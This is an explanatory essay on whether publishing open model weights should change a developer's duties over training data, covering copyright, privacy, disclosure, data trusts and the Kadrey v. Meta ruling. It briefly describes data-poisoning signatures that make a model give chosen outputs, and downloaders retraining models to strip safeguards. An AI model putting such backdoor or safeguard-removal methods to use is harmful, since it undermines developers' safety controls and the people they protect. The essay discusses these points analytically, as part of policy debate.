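# Should releasing model weights change a developer's obligations over training data?

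## What is released with model weights, and what does a developer owe over training data?

Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it. Anyone can then download the model and use it without going through the developer. Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Both kinds of developer train on enormous collections of text, images, code and sound, and much of that material comes from people who never agreed to its use. Copyright law, data protection law and individual licences set conditions on its use.

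Developers, authors, privacy regulators and legislators disagree about whether publishing the weights should change those conditions. The answer matters more as downloadable models improve. When Amazon (2026) released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, it reported that Ergo solved 65% of the tasks in an in-house software engineering test. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic keeps on its own servers, solved 85%, and Anthropic's previous-generation Opus 4.8 solved 41%. On that test, at least, a model that anyone can copy outperformed one that customers were recently paying to use.

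### How data becomes weights

A model of this kind is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the output is noise. The developer gathers text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds it through the network a stretch at a time. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "bring the water to the", an untrained network gives "boil" no better odds than "Tuesday". The training software compares the prediction with the token that came next, works out which way each weight would have to move to make that token more likely, and shifts the weights slightly in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next stretch. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues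 (2026) stress that the network picks up the resulting patterns from the examples and that nobody writes them in by hand.

According to the model card (a public fact sheet) for the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the larger model in the same family, which has 70 billion weights, was trained on 17 trillion tokens. That is about 240 tokens per weight, far too many for the weights to hold a full copy of the training data. They may still hold parts of it, since models retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

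This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights using smaller amounts of more carefully chosen material, such as sample answers, human ratings of the model's replies, or text from a stronger model. Both stages shape the same set of numbers, and no part of the file corresponds to one novelist or one newspaper, so a developer who later learns that a collection was pirated has no simple way to remove its contribution.

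### What a person can do with downloaded weights

Someone who uses a hosted chatbot sends text to a company's computers and gets text back. The company chooses which version of the model to run, filters what goes in and comes out, and can close the user's account. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or continue its training on their own examples, but the altered model stays on the company's machines and under its rules.

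Model weights are downloaded as a file, which can be very large. The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the weights of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion numbers and 1.56 terabytes. Few people own hardware that can run such a model, but smaller ones run on ordinary equipment, and people can use them without sending anything to an outside firm. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the Swiss canton of Ticino uses the first version of Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without a commercial provider, and how Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, hosts the model in its own newsroom. Bajour's journalists also use a tool they built on it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts.

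A downloader can also change the model. Hospitals can adapt it to medical notes, and speakers of a minority language can train it further on their own texts. Downstream developers, who adapt a released model or build a product on it, start from something that may have cost its maker hundreds of millions of dollars. But a malicious user can also train away the refusals and other safeguards that the developer put in. A licence may forbid this, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers have little means of enforcing such terms once others have the file.

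The developer also cannot get the file back. A hosting site can delete its own copy, but not the copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Many copies also pass through intermediaries. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of groups that compress and repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A company with a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, whereas the Swiss AI Initiative can only advise people who hold Apertus to download new weights every six months.

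People who download a model's weights do not get a list of its training data, and they cannot read the names of books or websites from the weights. Researchers can probe a model for particular passages, but to know what the developer collected, they need the developer to publish or describe the data.

### From closed to fully open

Openness therefore comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues describe seven, from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models that anyone may download, with data and code, and use without restriction. Three broad positions on that scale matter most for questions about training data.

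A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are current examples. The public can use them, often cheaply, on the developer's terms.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, regardless of what the developer withholds about its data and code. Ergo is one example. Amazon presented its release as a response to customers who want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data, both of which require only the weights. Kimi K3 is another example, and it shows how little information may come with the weights. NVIDIA's model card for it lists the size of the text data, the size of the image data, the collection method and the labelling method all as "Undisclosed".

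A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and its training data, or enough information to rebuild that data. The clearest large example is Apertus 1.5, which the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released on 24 July with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS (2026). The technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), lists five things that have to be open, which are weights, data, code, recipes (the exact training procedure) and values (the principles that govern the model's answers). The model carries Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use with few conditions, but users must give an email address and accept an acceptable use policy to get the files. That policy could put Apertus one step below the top of the seven-step scale on a strict reading. Olmicro, from the American research institute Ai2, is newer and much smaller. *Introducing Olmicro*, dated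 30 November 2026, presents five fully open models, the largest of which has 2.7 billion weights, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

Most developers who publish weights do not release the training data. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to check what developers had disclosed about 2,875 of the most downloaded models. Models with disclosed and available training data made up 79% of downloads up to 2022, but only about 39% from January to August 2025. Downloads are a rough guide to use, and small research models dominated the early figures, but these limitations are unlikely to account for so large a fall. The Apertus team attributes the scarcity of fully open models to the growing complexity and cost of building language models, and acknowledges that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight models.

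Developers and journalists call almost any model with downloadable weights "open source", whether or not its training data is public. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, requires detailed information about training data before it applies the term to an AI model. The EU AI Act's definition depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes about the model, and does not require the training data to be public.

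### Five duties over training data

Amazon's *Generative AI Development Disclosure*, a general statement about its generative AI services, illustrates why training data creates obligations. It lists licensed, proprietary and synthetic datasets, open-source datasets, and publicly available content, including web pages collected by software. It adds that these may contain rights-protected material and, in some cases, personal information. The resulting obligations fall into five groups.

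1. A lawful basis for copying works. Assembling a training set means making copies, and copyright law generally reserves copying to the rights holder. The developer needs either permission, usually in the form of a licence, or a legal exception. In the United States developers rely on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without permission and that courts judge on four factors. In the EU they look to the text and data mining exception, which allows copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis.

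2. Respect for opt-outs and licence terms. An opt-out is a rights holder's reservation against text and data mining, such as a machine-readable notice on a website. Licences have terms of their own, for instance that a reuser must credit the author or may not earn money from the work. The developers of *Apertus 1.5* applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively, so that a recent notice also removed pages that crawlers had collected years before.

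3. Protection of personal data. Web pages are full of names, addresses, photographs and medical histories, and European data protection law covers such details even when they are public. The duty begins before training, when the developer decides what to strip out, and continues afterwards, when people ask for their details to be removed. The Apertus team filters out identifying information and gives an address for such requests.

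4. Disclosure of what the developer used. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish an account of their training content, the public training summary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies to models under free and open-source licences too. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), who assess these summaries, treat them as a way for people to exercise their rights: a photographer who cannot find out whether a developer used her pictures is in no position to object. Disclosure does not reliably come with open weights. In the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker, there is a summary for the closed GPT-6 Astra and none for GPT-OSS, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025.

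5. Screening out and correcting unlawful or dangerous material. Collections on this scale can include images of child sexual abuse, stolen records, or instructions for making weapons. The developer has to look for such material before training and act when somebody reports it later. For open-weight models the early search matters more, because downloaders can undo safeguards that a developer adds at the end. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective as later defences against people who retrain a model to do harm, though it may also cost the model some useful abilities.

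The five obligations are not equally binding. EU law requires disclosure, American judges decide how far fair use reaches, and much screening is voluntary. The obligations can also conflict. A developer who publishes a whole dataset discloses everything in it, but also republishes any private details or copyrighted passages that the filters missed.

### Three possible answers

Bengio and colleagues describe a general debate over whether open-weight models should face special requirements, such as stricter testing before release, or receive special exemptions, such as from reporting rules. For training data, releasing weights could increase a developer's obligations, reduce them, or leave them unchanged, and the answer need not be the same for all five duties.

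Releasing model weights might reduce a developer's obligations over training data. On this view, a developer who gives a model away returns something to the public whose work went into it, and so deserves more latitude than one who only sells access.

Releasing model weights might not change a developer's obligations over training data. Those obligations protect authors and the people the data describe, whose interests are the same whether the model is offered through a paid service or as a download.

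Releasing model weights might increase a developer's obligations over training data, because nobody can recall published weights. Any wrong in the training data therefore affects every copy, including those that other companies build into products and sell.

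## Does giving the model away justify using more data?

People who want lighter duties for open releases usually see them as an exchange in which the developer takes data from the public and gives back a model. The argument has the following steps.

1. A developer who uses other people's writing, pictures or personal details needs a justification.
2. Benefit to the public can supply one, even where the people concerned did not agree.
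3. Free weights bring the public benefits that closed models do not.
4. So a developer who publishes weights may use data that the developer of a closed model may not, or may use it on easier terms.

Few people reject the second step outright. Reviewers quote novels and search engines copy web pages without asking, and the law allows this largely because the public benefits. People disagree about how much the public gains from released weights, and about whether the conclusion follows. The four steps omit two conditions for a benefit to justify taking extra data. The developer must need that data to produce the benefit, and nobody harmed by the taking can have a claim strong enough to block it.

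### Who argues this way

The clearest recent statement of the argument is *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that American labs face restrictions on training data that foreign labs do not, and that "US policy must reduce this additional friction" if American open source models are to lead. By open source he means models with downloadable weights. He also defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". If that principle is sound, it applies whether or not a developer releases the weights. As AdNews noted in *Zuckerberg's AI manifesto* (2026), he did not address copyright directly, although the Australian government had just promised to strengthen it against AI companies. Meta's lawyers have made a related argument in an American court.

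Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued from the side of smaller developers in *To Support AI, Defend the Open Internet and Fair Use* (2024). US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Levine calculated that OpenAI would owe $2.25 billion if each of the 15,000 signatories of an Authors Guild letter won that sum for one book. He expected rich companies to cope by buying licences and using data they already hold, while small developers, and people in poorer countries who adapt open models, would go without. However, Levine defends fair use for every developer and doesn't ask for special treatment for those who release weights.

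Some public-interest groups share part of this view. Fortune (2026) quoted Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch on his best day" but right about the importance of open-source AI. Someone can agree that open models matter without supporting looser data rules. In *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) consider the argument from the perspective of the communities whose data developers took. They include people from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and from European universities and research institutes. Many developers, they write, "fall back on claims concerning model 'openness'" as their way of returning value to those communities.

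These people make different claims. Some treat release as repayment to those whose work went into the model, so it has to reach those contributors. Others treat it as a benefit to the public at large, whoever contributed, so the benefit only has to be large enough. Zuckerberg mainly argues that release stops a few companies or governments from controlling the technology, which requires moving some control out of the companies' hands.

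### What release adds to a free chatbot

A company can do a great deal for the public without releasing a model's weights. Zuckerberg promises free versions of Meta's AI agents to billions of people, and those would run on Meta's computers. Most people who ask a chatbot for help with a letter would notice no difference if the company also released the weights. Therefore, only the additional benefits of release can count in favour of a special rule for released models.

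Releasing the weights gives researchers a fixed model to study. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper arguing for publicly funded AI, that outsiders testing a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are testing, and that the company can watch them or withdraw their access. Someone who holds the weights can repeat a test years later. But Tan and colleagues add that without the training data, researchers can only observe the model's outputs, and cannot check the developer's safety claims or fully explain the model's behaviour. Much of the research benefit therefore depends on the developer publishing the data as well.

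Local use is a second gain, as the Ticino administration and the Basel newsroom found with Apertus, but it takes equipment. Meta presents Muse Spark Open, whose weights it published on 15 October, as a model for the desktop. The setup it describes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) is two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", because most people also need computing power, engineers and an interface to use them. They compare the situation to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that no reader can find a book without hiring a guide.

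Speakers of smaller languages may gain the most per person from released weights, because companies have little commercial reason to improve hosted models for them. Tan and colleagues list models that European groups trained for Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian, among others. Those groups relied mainly on public computing grants, which were split among so many projects that none could afford to train a leading model. These examples support releasing weights, but they are weak evidence for giving large companies easier data rules.

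Releasing the weights also lets companies compete to sell the same model. Seven companies offered Muse Spark Open through their own services on the day of release, so a customer who dislikes one host's price can switch to another. The owner of a closed model decides who may sell it. Meta still kept some control through a licence whose "limited commercial terms" allow "many developers", but not all, to use the model for free.

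Releasing the weights does bring extra benefits, but they go first to people with the skills and hardware to use them. Everyone else has to wait for somebody to build something with the weights.

### Has the developer repaid the contributors?

A training set might include the words of a Wikipedia editor, a professional novelist, and a woman who described her illness on a patients' forum some years ago.

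The editor agreed in advance, under Wikipedia's licence, that anyone may reuse her text, even for profit, provided that they credit the source and share adaptations on the same terms. A free model also looks like a return in kind, since she gave knowledge away and gets a free tool back. She might use it to translate articles into a language with few editors, one of the benefits Noroozian and colleagues hope for.

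Even when a developer releases its model weights, websites still pay for the traffic from the crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, that collected its training data. Noroozian and colleagues report that crawlers account for 65% of the Wikimedia projects' most expensive traffic, and that bandwidth for multimedia downloads has grown by 50% since January 2024. If the developer also published its cleaned data, the next company might at least not need to crawl Wikimedia again.

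The editor also stands to lose readers and colleagues. Huang and Siddarth (2023), in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*, discuss the "paradox of reuse", in which people who get their answers from a model stop visiting the sites that supplied them, and so stop contributing. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, provides some evidence of this. Research cited by Noroozian and colleagues found that six months after ChatGPT launched, activity there was 25% lower than the trend on comparable Russian and Chinese sites implied. ChatGPT is a closed product, but a programmer who gets the answer from a downloaded model has just as little reason to visit the forum.

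If a developer trains a model on a novelist's books without her consent and then releases the weights, she can download the same file as someone who contributed nothing. Whether that is proportionate depends on whether we compare it with her contribution to the model or with what she could lose. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) observes that a few items of data probably make no significant difference to a finished model, which is why no single contributor can bargain. Compared with a contribution that small, a free download might even be generous, but it is not generous compared with the income she could lose. The paper's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which earned fees for OpenAI while some customers used it instead of hiring an artist. If OpenAI had published the weights, it might have collected less, but the artists would have lost the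 same commissions.

The idea that release repays people for their data fits the forum poster worst, because she wrote for other patients and was not selling anything. Release could still benefit her considerably, since she could ask a model on her own computer about her symptoms without telling a company, as she would have to with a hosted chatbot. But her complaint would be that strangers might learn about her illness, and access to the model would not undo that.

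### Is the benefit to everyone else enough?

The obvious objection to the repayment argument is that most of the benefit goes to people other than the contributors. A defender of release can accept this and point out that taxpayers fund schools for other people's children, and few people think this wrongs childless taxpayers. The comparison is partly fair, but legislators set taxes, voters can remove them, and the burden falls roughly according to means. An AI developer decides alone whose work to take and what to give back, and the novelist bears more of the burden than a reader who published nothing.

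A novelist whose work is used for training has less reason to complain where copyright law already allows a use because it benefits the public. Levine cites the Google Books case, in which the court allowed Google to scan millions of books without permission because this helped readers learn about the books without undermining the market for them. If a model affects the novelist as a search index does, the public benefit may well be enough to justify training on her work. If people read the model's fiction instead of hers, the comparison fails, whether they pay for access to the model or download it.

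The forum poster's interest is different, because a large benefit to other people does not by itself cancel a person's claim to keep her illness private. The best reply is that societies sometimes trade privacy for public benefit, as when hospitals and universities study patient records, in some cases without asking each patient. But they also keep the records confidential and control who sees them, and a developer who publishes weights has given up that control. Noroozian and colleagues note that "unlearning", which means removing particular content from a trained model, is not an effective remedy once weights are public. So the medical comparison supports using her post in a project with similar safeguards more than it supports using it in a model anyone can download.

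One post among billions often leaves no trace in the trained model, as a developer might argue, though how often has to be measured. But the developer could also remove identifying details before training. If filtering preserves the public benefit, that benefit doesn't justify keeping the details.

The whole argument also depends on whether the benefit of release requires the extra data. The Apertus team honoured opt-outs, filtered personal information and still published everything. Some of the gap between its models and the best open-weight ones may come from the data it gave up, though money and computing power also explain a good deal. Neither Levine nor Zuckerberg estimates how much worse open models would be under the current rules, so it is hard to know what the public would gain from looser ones.

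### Does release check concentrated power?

Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. He wants many people and businesses to hold capable systems that check one another, as competitors do in an economy. This version of the argument does not depend on anyone getting a fair return, so to answer it the novelist has to show that her interest outweighs the danger or that release does little to reduce it.

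Levine gives the argument some force on data. If every developer had to buy licences, only the richest companies would be left training models. Huang and Siddarth, who are much less friendly to the industry, share this worry. They write that strict licensing could favour firms that own large private collections, and that big rights holders might rewrite their standard contracts to acquire training rights. The novelist could then establish that developers need a licence but receive little of the money they pay for it.

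On the other side, Fortune reported that critics found Zuckerberg's message self-serving. An exemption for open releases would help Meta, which already holds vast amounts of its users' data and is among the few companies that can pay for the largest training runs. Publishing one model does not change who can afford to build the next. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West developed this criticism of "open" AI in 2024. Tan and colleagues draw on it when they warn that volunteers who improve open models and tools may be "fueling a pipeline that concentrates power", because large firms can absorb the improvements.

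Chan and colleagues distinguish the power to use a model freely from the power to decide together how companies build and use such models, and with whose data. Release spreads the first kind of power but does almost nothing to spread the second. They argue that it may even make collective decisions harder to carry out, because a society cannot easily restrict a use it dislikes once anyone can run the model. The Wikipedia editor gets a tool that no company can take away, but no say in how the next developer treats Wikipedia. The forum poster may be safer as a citizen when many people have capable models, but if a model has retained her post, she would much prefer that only one company had a copy.

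### What happens when the gifts stop?

A benefit that depends on a company's goodwill can end quickly, as Meta's record shows. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta changed course again in August, when it published Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, under a licence that ABC News called "permissive" in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed in October, which Chen (2026) reported as a reversal in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

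Meta still releases weights, but not those of its best model. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta rates Muse Spark Open below Muse Wonder, which it had launched three days earlier. AiSeek counts only Glimmer and Spark Open as open-weight models in the Muse series, which leaves Wonder closed.

Defenders of release can fairly reply that each release is a lasting benefit, because Meta can stop releasing models but cannot take back what people have already downloaded. This argument is stronger for the downloaded files than for the right to use them. Tan and colleagues point out that the licence for Llama, Meta's earlier family of models, was explicitly revocable.

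A harder problem is that a developer copies the data before training but decides about release afterwards, perhaps many months later, when it knows how good the model is and what rivals are doing. When the copying happens, there is no release to weigh in its favour. A company could justify gathering data by pointing to its open releases, then keep the best model it trains and publish a weaker one. A legislator who wanted to reward release would have to bind the developer beforehand, for instance by requiring it to publish the weights or delete the data and the model. Tan and colleagues want private companies to make commitments on openness, under compulsion if necessary. In his essay, Zuckerberg promises to resume releasing "some open source models soon", which leaves him free to choose which ones.

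### Does training on common data create a duty to release?

Zuckerberg asks for easier access to data so that American open models can lead. Some writers start instead from the data companies have already taken and ask what they owe in return. Huang and Siddarth ask how far public data creates an obligation to pass value back to the people who made it. On this view, a company owes something as soon as it trains on the digital commons, the shared stock of encyclopedias, forums, free software and other online material. Publishing the weights might meet part of that obligation, but it would not entitle the company to take more data.

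A duty to release suits the Wikipedia editor, who works under a similar rule. It helps the novelist less, since she wants to be asked and paid. For the forum poster it would be perverse, because the more personal material a company had used, the stronger its duty would be to give everyone the model. That may be one reason the best-known proposals of this kind involve something other than releasing weights. Huang and Siddarth suggest that companies contribute high-quality datasets to the commons, fund shared bodies to monitor and audit models, and give ownership stakes or governance rights to people who supply data for fine-tuning. They are sceptical about paying individuals for web data, since much of it is hard to trace to an owner and payment would reward people for posting more.

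Chan and colleagues propose a public data trust, a national body run by trustees with a legal duty to the public. It would collect training data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The money would support the commons, including an artists' fund modeled on a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs. The novelist could benefit from the fund, and the poster could go to one place to request erasure across every commercial model that used the trust's data.

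The hard part is checking that a developer used only the trust's data. Chan and colleagues suggest three measures:

- The trust would plant secret signatures in the data, so that a model trained on it gives a particular answer to a particular input. Earlier research had shown that altering 0.01% of a collection of captioned images could be enough to make a model give a chosen caption for a chosen picture.
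- The developer would hand over saved stages of the training run, and the trust would repeat some of the steps to see whether they lead to the same weights.
- The company that supplies the computers would confirm that the model in service is the one the trust had checked.

They admit that there may not yet be a signature method that is both reliable and hard to detect, and that the checks would be expensive. Publishing the weights would make the final check easier, since anyone could inspect the file.

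The trust also conflicts with open release in other ways. To stop people from flooding the web with low-quality text, it might require developers to offer models only through a controlled interface, which would rule out publishing the weights. It would also collect little from a share of a developer's revenue if the developer gives its model away and other companies charge for running it. In 2023, Chan and colleagues gave open-source developers a low priority because they had in mind non-profit groups, which they expected to lack the money and computing power to keep up. The leading open-weight models now come from companies such as Meta and Moonshot and are only months behind the best closed models, so a trust designed today could not leave open developers for later. Chan and colleagues also recognized that companies or governments might capture the trust, and that it would lose bargaining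 power as developers trained more on text that models had written.

Creative Commons, the non-profit organisation behind the licences that Wikipedia uses, has tried a lighter approach. Its CC signals project, started in 2025, lets a data holder, such as the steward of a large collection, state criteria that AI developers must meet. *CC Signals* (2025) lists the project's aims as reciprocity, recognition and sustainability. A museum could ask for credit, money or, in principle, a published model. Unlike Zuckerberg's position, this approach lets the contributor's side, rather than the company releasing the weights, choose what is given in return.

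A signal works only if developers respect it. In *Update on CC Signals* (April 2026), Creative Commons discussed the conditions that had made creators' preferences "so easy to ignore" and widened the project beyond signalling. *From Signals to Infrastructure* (May 2026) described the new aim as "rebalancing power". The design also favours people whose work is in an organised collection. Wikimedia could speak for the editor, and perhaps a publisher for the novelist. The operator of the patients' forum could set terms for the whole archive, but the woman who posted there would have a say only if the operator asked her.

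## Have US courts given credit for free release?

A Creative Commons signal is only a request that a developer give something back, but a US court can make a developer pay for what it copied unless the copying is fair use. If giving a model away makes the copying behind it more acceptable, US courts would probably account for that when deciding fair use.

*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in June 2025, is the most directly relevant ruling. Thirteen authors sued Meta for downloading their books from "shadow libraries", online collections that offer books for free regardless of copyright, and training its Llama models on them. Meta let the public download Llama without charge. It won on the training claim, but the free release contributed almost nothing to its victory, and some of the judge's reasoning could count against open-weight developers in later cases.

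### The four factors

The Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education. Judges mainly ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose and does not simply replace the original.
2. The nature of the copied work. Novels and films get more protection than computer code.
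3. How much of the work the defendant copied, and whether that was reasonable for the purpose.
4. The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), by Judge Vince Chhabria, treats market effect as the most important fair use factor, as the Supreme Court has. Copyright gives people a reason to write, and they lose it if others may copy their books in ways that ruin sales. Judges weigh the factors together, so a highly transformative use can survive some market harm, though severe harm can still defeat it. The defendant has to prove the defence, and one who fails can often continue by buying a licence.

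The four fair use factors don't mention free release. A developer's lawyers can raise it under purpose, by arguing that a free product is not commercial, or under market effect, where judges also consider benefits to the public. Authors' lawyers can use it against the developer, because free text competes with books that people have to buy.

### A free licence and a trillion-dollar forecast

Chhabria noted that anyone could download the Llama models for noncommercial use, subject to some restrictions, and that Llama 2 and 3 were also free for commercial use. But he concluded that Meta had developed Llama for commercial reasons, citing its own estimate that generative AI would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in revenue in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over the next ten years. The estimate covered all of Meta's generative AI, so most of the money would presumably come from products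 built on the models, and a company can give away one part of its business to earn more from the rest.

Meta's commercial motive did not hurt its case much either. People use Llama to edit emails, translate passages or write code, whereas they read the authors' books for entertainment or education. Chhabria thought this difference in purpose was so large that the commercial motive could not tip the factor towards the authors. Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the same court had also emphasised how transformative the technology was, so a developer that does not release its weights did as well as Meta on the question that decided this factor.

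One passage in Chhabria's reasoning does favour wide access. Law professors who supported the authors had compared training a model to a person reading a book. Chhabria replied that a professor who copies a book for a student helps one person, while Meta made "a tool that anyone can use", which could multiply creative work far more. Free weights fit that description, but so does a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser, and he did not distinguish between them.

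He left more room for non-profit purposes, writing that training on copyrighted books for medical research or national security, for example, might be fair use even if it did some harm to the market. This distinction depends on why the developer trained the model, not on whether it releases the weights. A research hospital that kept its model private might therefore have a better defence than a company that published its weights.

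### When is a free model commercial?

Training is hard to classify as commercial or noncommercial when one organisation trains a model and another earns money from it. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a 2025 report by the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, discusses this problem. Several groups of rights holders had warned the Office about "data laundering", in which a company pays a university or non-profit to assemble a dataset or train a model in the name of research, then builds a commercial product on the result.

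To decide whether a use is commercial, the Office would look at each act separately (collecting the data, training on it, distributing the weights) and at any money passing between the organisations, rather than at whether each one is a charity or a company. A non-profit that sells subscriptions to its model is acting commercially. A university that trains a model with no commercial partner has a stronger case that its copying is noncommercial, even if someone unconnected to it later builds a product on the model.

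The report also contains one of the more favourable official statements about open release. The Office wrote that a company with a research arm could train a model and give the public the weights to experiment with or build products on. In that case, it said, the link between the copying and any profit might be too weak for the use to count as commercial.

A footnote substantially limits this point. A company that releases weights may still be acting commercially if it uses the same model in its own paid products, or if it requires large commercial users to obtain a licence. Meta built its Meta AI assistant on Llama 3, and the Llama licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek separate terms. The commercial limits on Meta's newer Muse Spark Open raise the same difficulty. The Swiss universities that released Apertus under a permissive licence are much closer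 to the Office's example.

Courts have disagreed about whether a better reputation counts as profit when a work is given away. The Copyright Office cites a case about an archbishop who gave members of his faith free access to a monastery's texts. The appeals court found that he had profited, partly because he stood to gain recognition in his religious community. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), a different appeals court refused to treat a non-profit's better reputation as commercial gain, because nearly every successful charity would then count as a business. The disagreement matters for open-weight developers because reputation and the goodwill of outside programmers are among the main things a company gets from a free release.

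### Does the public benefit count?

Meta had also argued that Llama served the public. It wrote in a court filing, which the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, that platforms built on its open-source models could bring "potentially life-saving services" to market. Chhabria gave little weight to this argument, which resembles the claim that a large enough public benefit can justify taking data.

Under Supreme Court precedent, the public benefits that matter most here are those connected with the creation of new expression. Chhabria therefore wrote that help with a tax return was "not especially relevant". By the same reasoning, much of the value of local medical tools or private translation would count for little. He accepted that training on books would probably make Llama better at helping people write and more useful to researchers who develop software. These benefits "slightly" favoured Meta,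 but he did not say that the free licence made them larger.

Meta argued more broadly that the public interest would suffer if developers had to pay for training text. Judge Chhabria called the idea that having to pay would stop the technology "nonsense". He pointed out that a developer who loses a fair use case has to get permission, and Meta had once been willing to pay for it. The company's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences. Meta gave up on licensing partly because publishers often did not hold the necessary rights. After the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg, the company used the pirated copies instead.

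This answer is convincing for a company that expects hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, but weaker for a small laboratory that gives its model away and has no income to pay thousands of authors. Chhabria's remark about non-profit training might protect some of these developers, but he did not discuss a small company that releases an open model and hopes to make money. The Copyright Office reasoned that if licensing proves impossible for some kinds of work, there is no functioning licensing market to harm, and the market factor may favour the developer. That reasoning would help more with forum posts than with novels, and it would apply equally to closed models.

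The US Copyright Office saw strong claims of public benefit on both sides, since new books and journalism benefit people too. It could not conclude that unlicensed training offered copyright-related benefits that would change the fair use balance.

### How free output can take more sales

Authors have several ways to argue that a model harms their market. They can argue that it reproduces their books, but Llama could produce no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' works. They can also argue that training without permission deprives them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected that argument as circular, because every unpaid use deprives the owner of a hypothetical fee, so accepting it would defeat every fair use defence.

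He found a theory called market dilution far more promising. A model can write many books and articles that copy no particular author but still draw readers away from human-written work. He thought Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose some. Agatha Christie's sales looked safe too, but large numbers of machine-written mysteries might stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

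Chhabria expected magazine articles to lose more of their market "especially if the AI-generated articles are made available for free". He also thought people might give away machine-written books because they cost so little to make.

Chhabria was discussing free output, not free weights, but releasing weights can make output cheaper. A company that hosts a model can charge by the word, limit how much each customer generates, or refuse to write whole novels. Someone who downloads the weights pays only for computing, faces no such limits, and can fine-tune the model on a popular genre. He noted that a developer could configure a model not to produce books, but downloaders could train that restriction away like any other safeguard.

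How much extra harm this causes is an open question, and nobody measured it in *Kadrey*. Readers can already get free articles and stories from hosted chatbots, so downloadable weights may make little difference to them. The weights probably matter more to someone who produces cheap e-books in bulk.

Meta won because the authors had hardly made the dilution argument. They left it out of their complaint and their motion for summary judgment, a request for a ruling without a trial. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on the authors' sales, at least in the short period after it. The authors replied with a brief passage in an expert report about machine-written books appearing on Amazon. The passage did not show that Llama could write such books, that they competed with these thirteen authors' work, or how many sales were at stake. The authors also had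 no evidence comparing a model trained on copyrighted books with the same kind of model trained without them, which was the comparison Chhabria considered decisive.

The judge wrote that "in cases involving uses like Meta's, it seems like the plaintiffs will often win", provided they bring better evidence about the market. His ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case had not become a class action. According to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, they have asked him for permission to appeal, arguing that judges have already reached different answers.

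### Free lending in *Hachette*

Free access had already failed as a defence in *Hachette*. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, scanned printed books and lent the digital copies without charge. The appeals court in New York accepted that this was noncommercial, because the Archive did not profit directly from the books and its income from an affiliate partnership was too loosely connected to them. The Archive still lost, because readers could download an identical copy of a publisher's book for free. The publishers had no sales figures to prove harm, and the Archive's expert testified that there was none, but the court thought it "self-evident" that such lending would cut sales if it became widespread.

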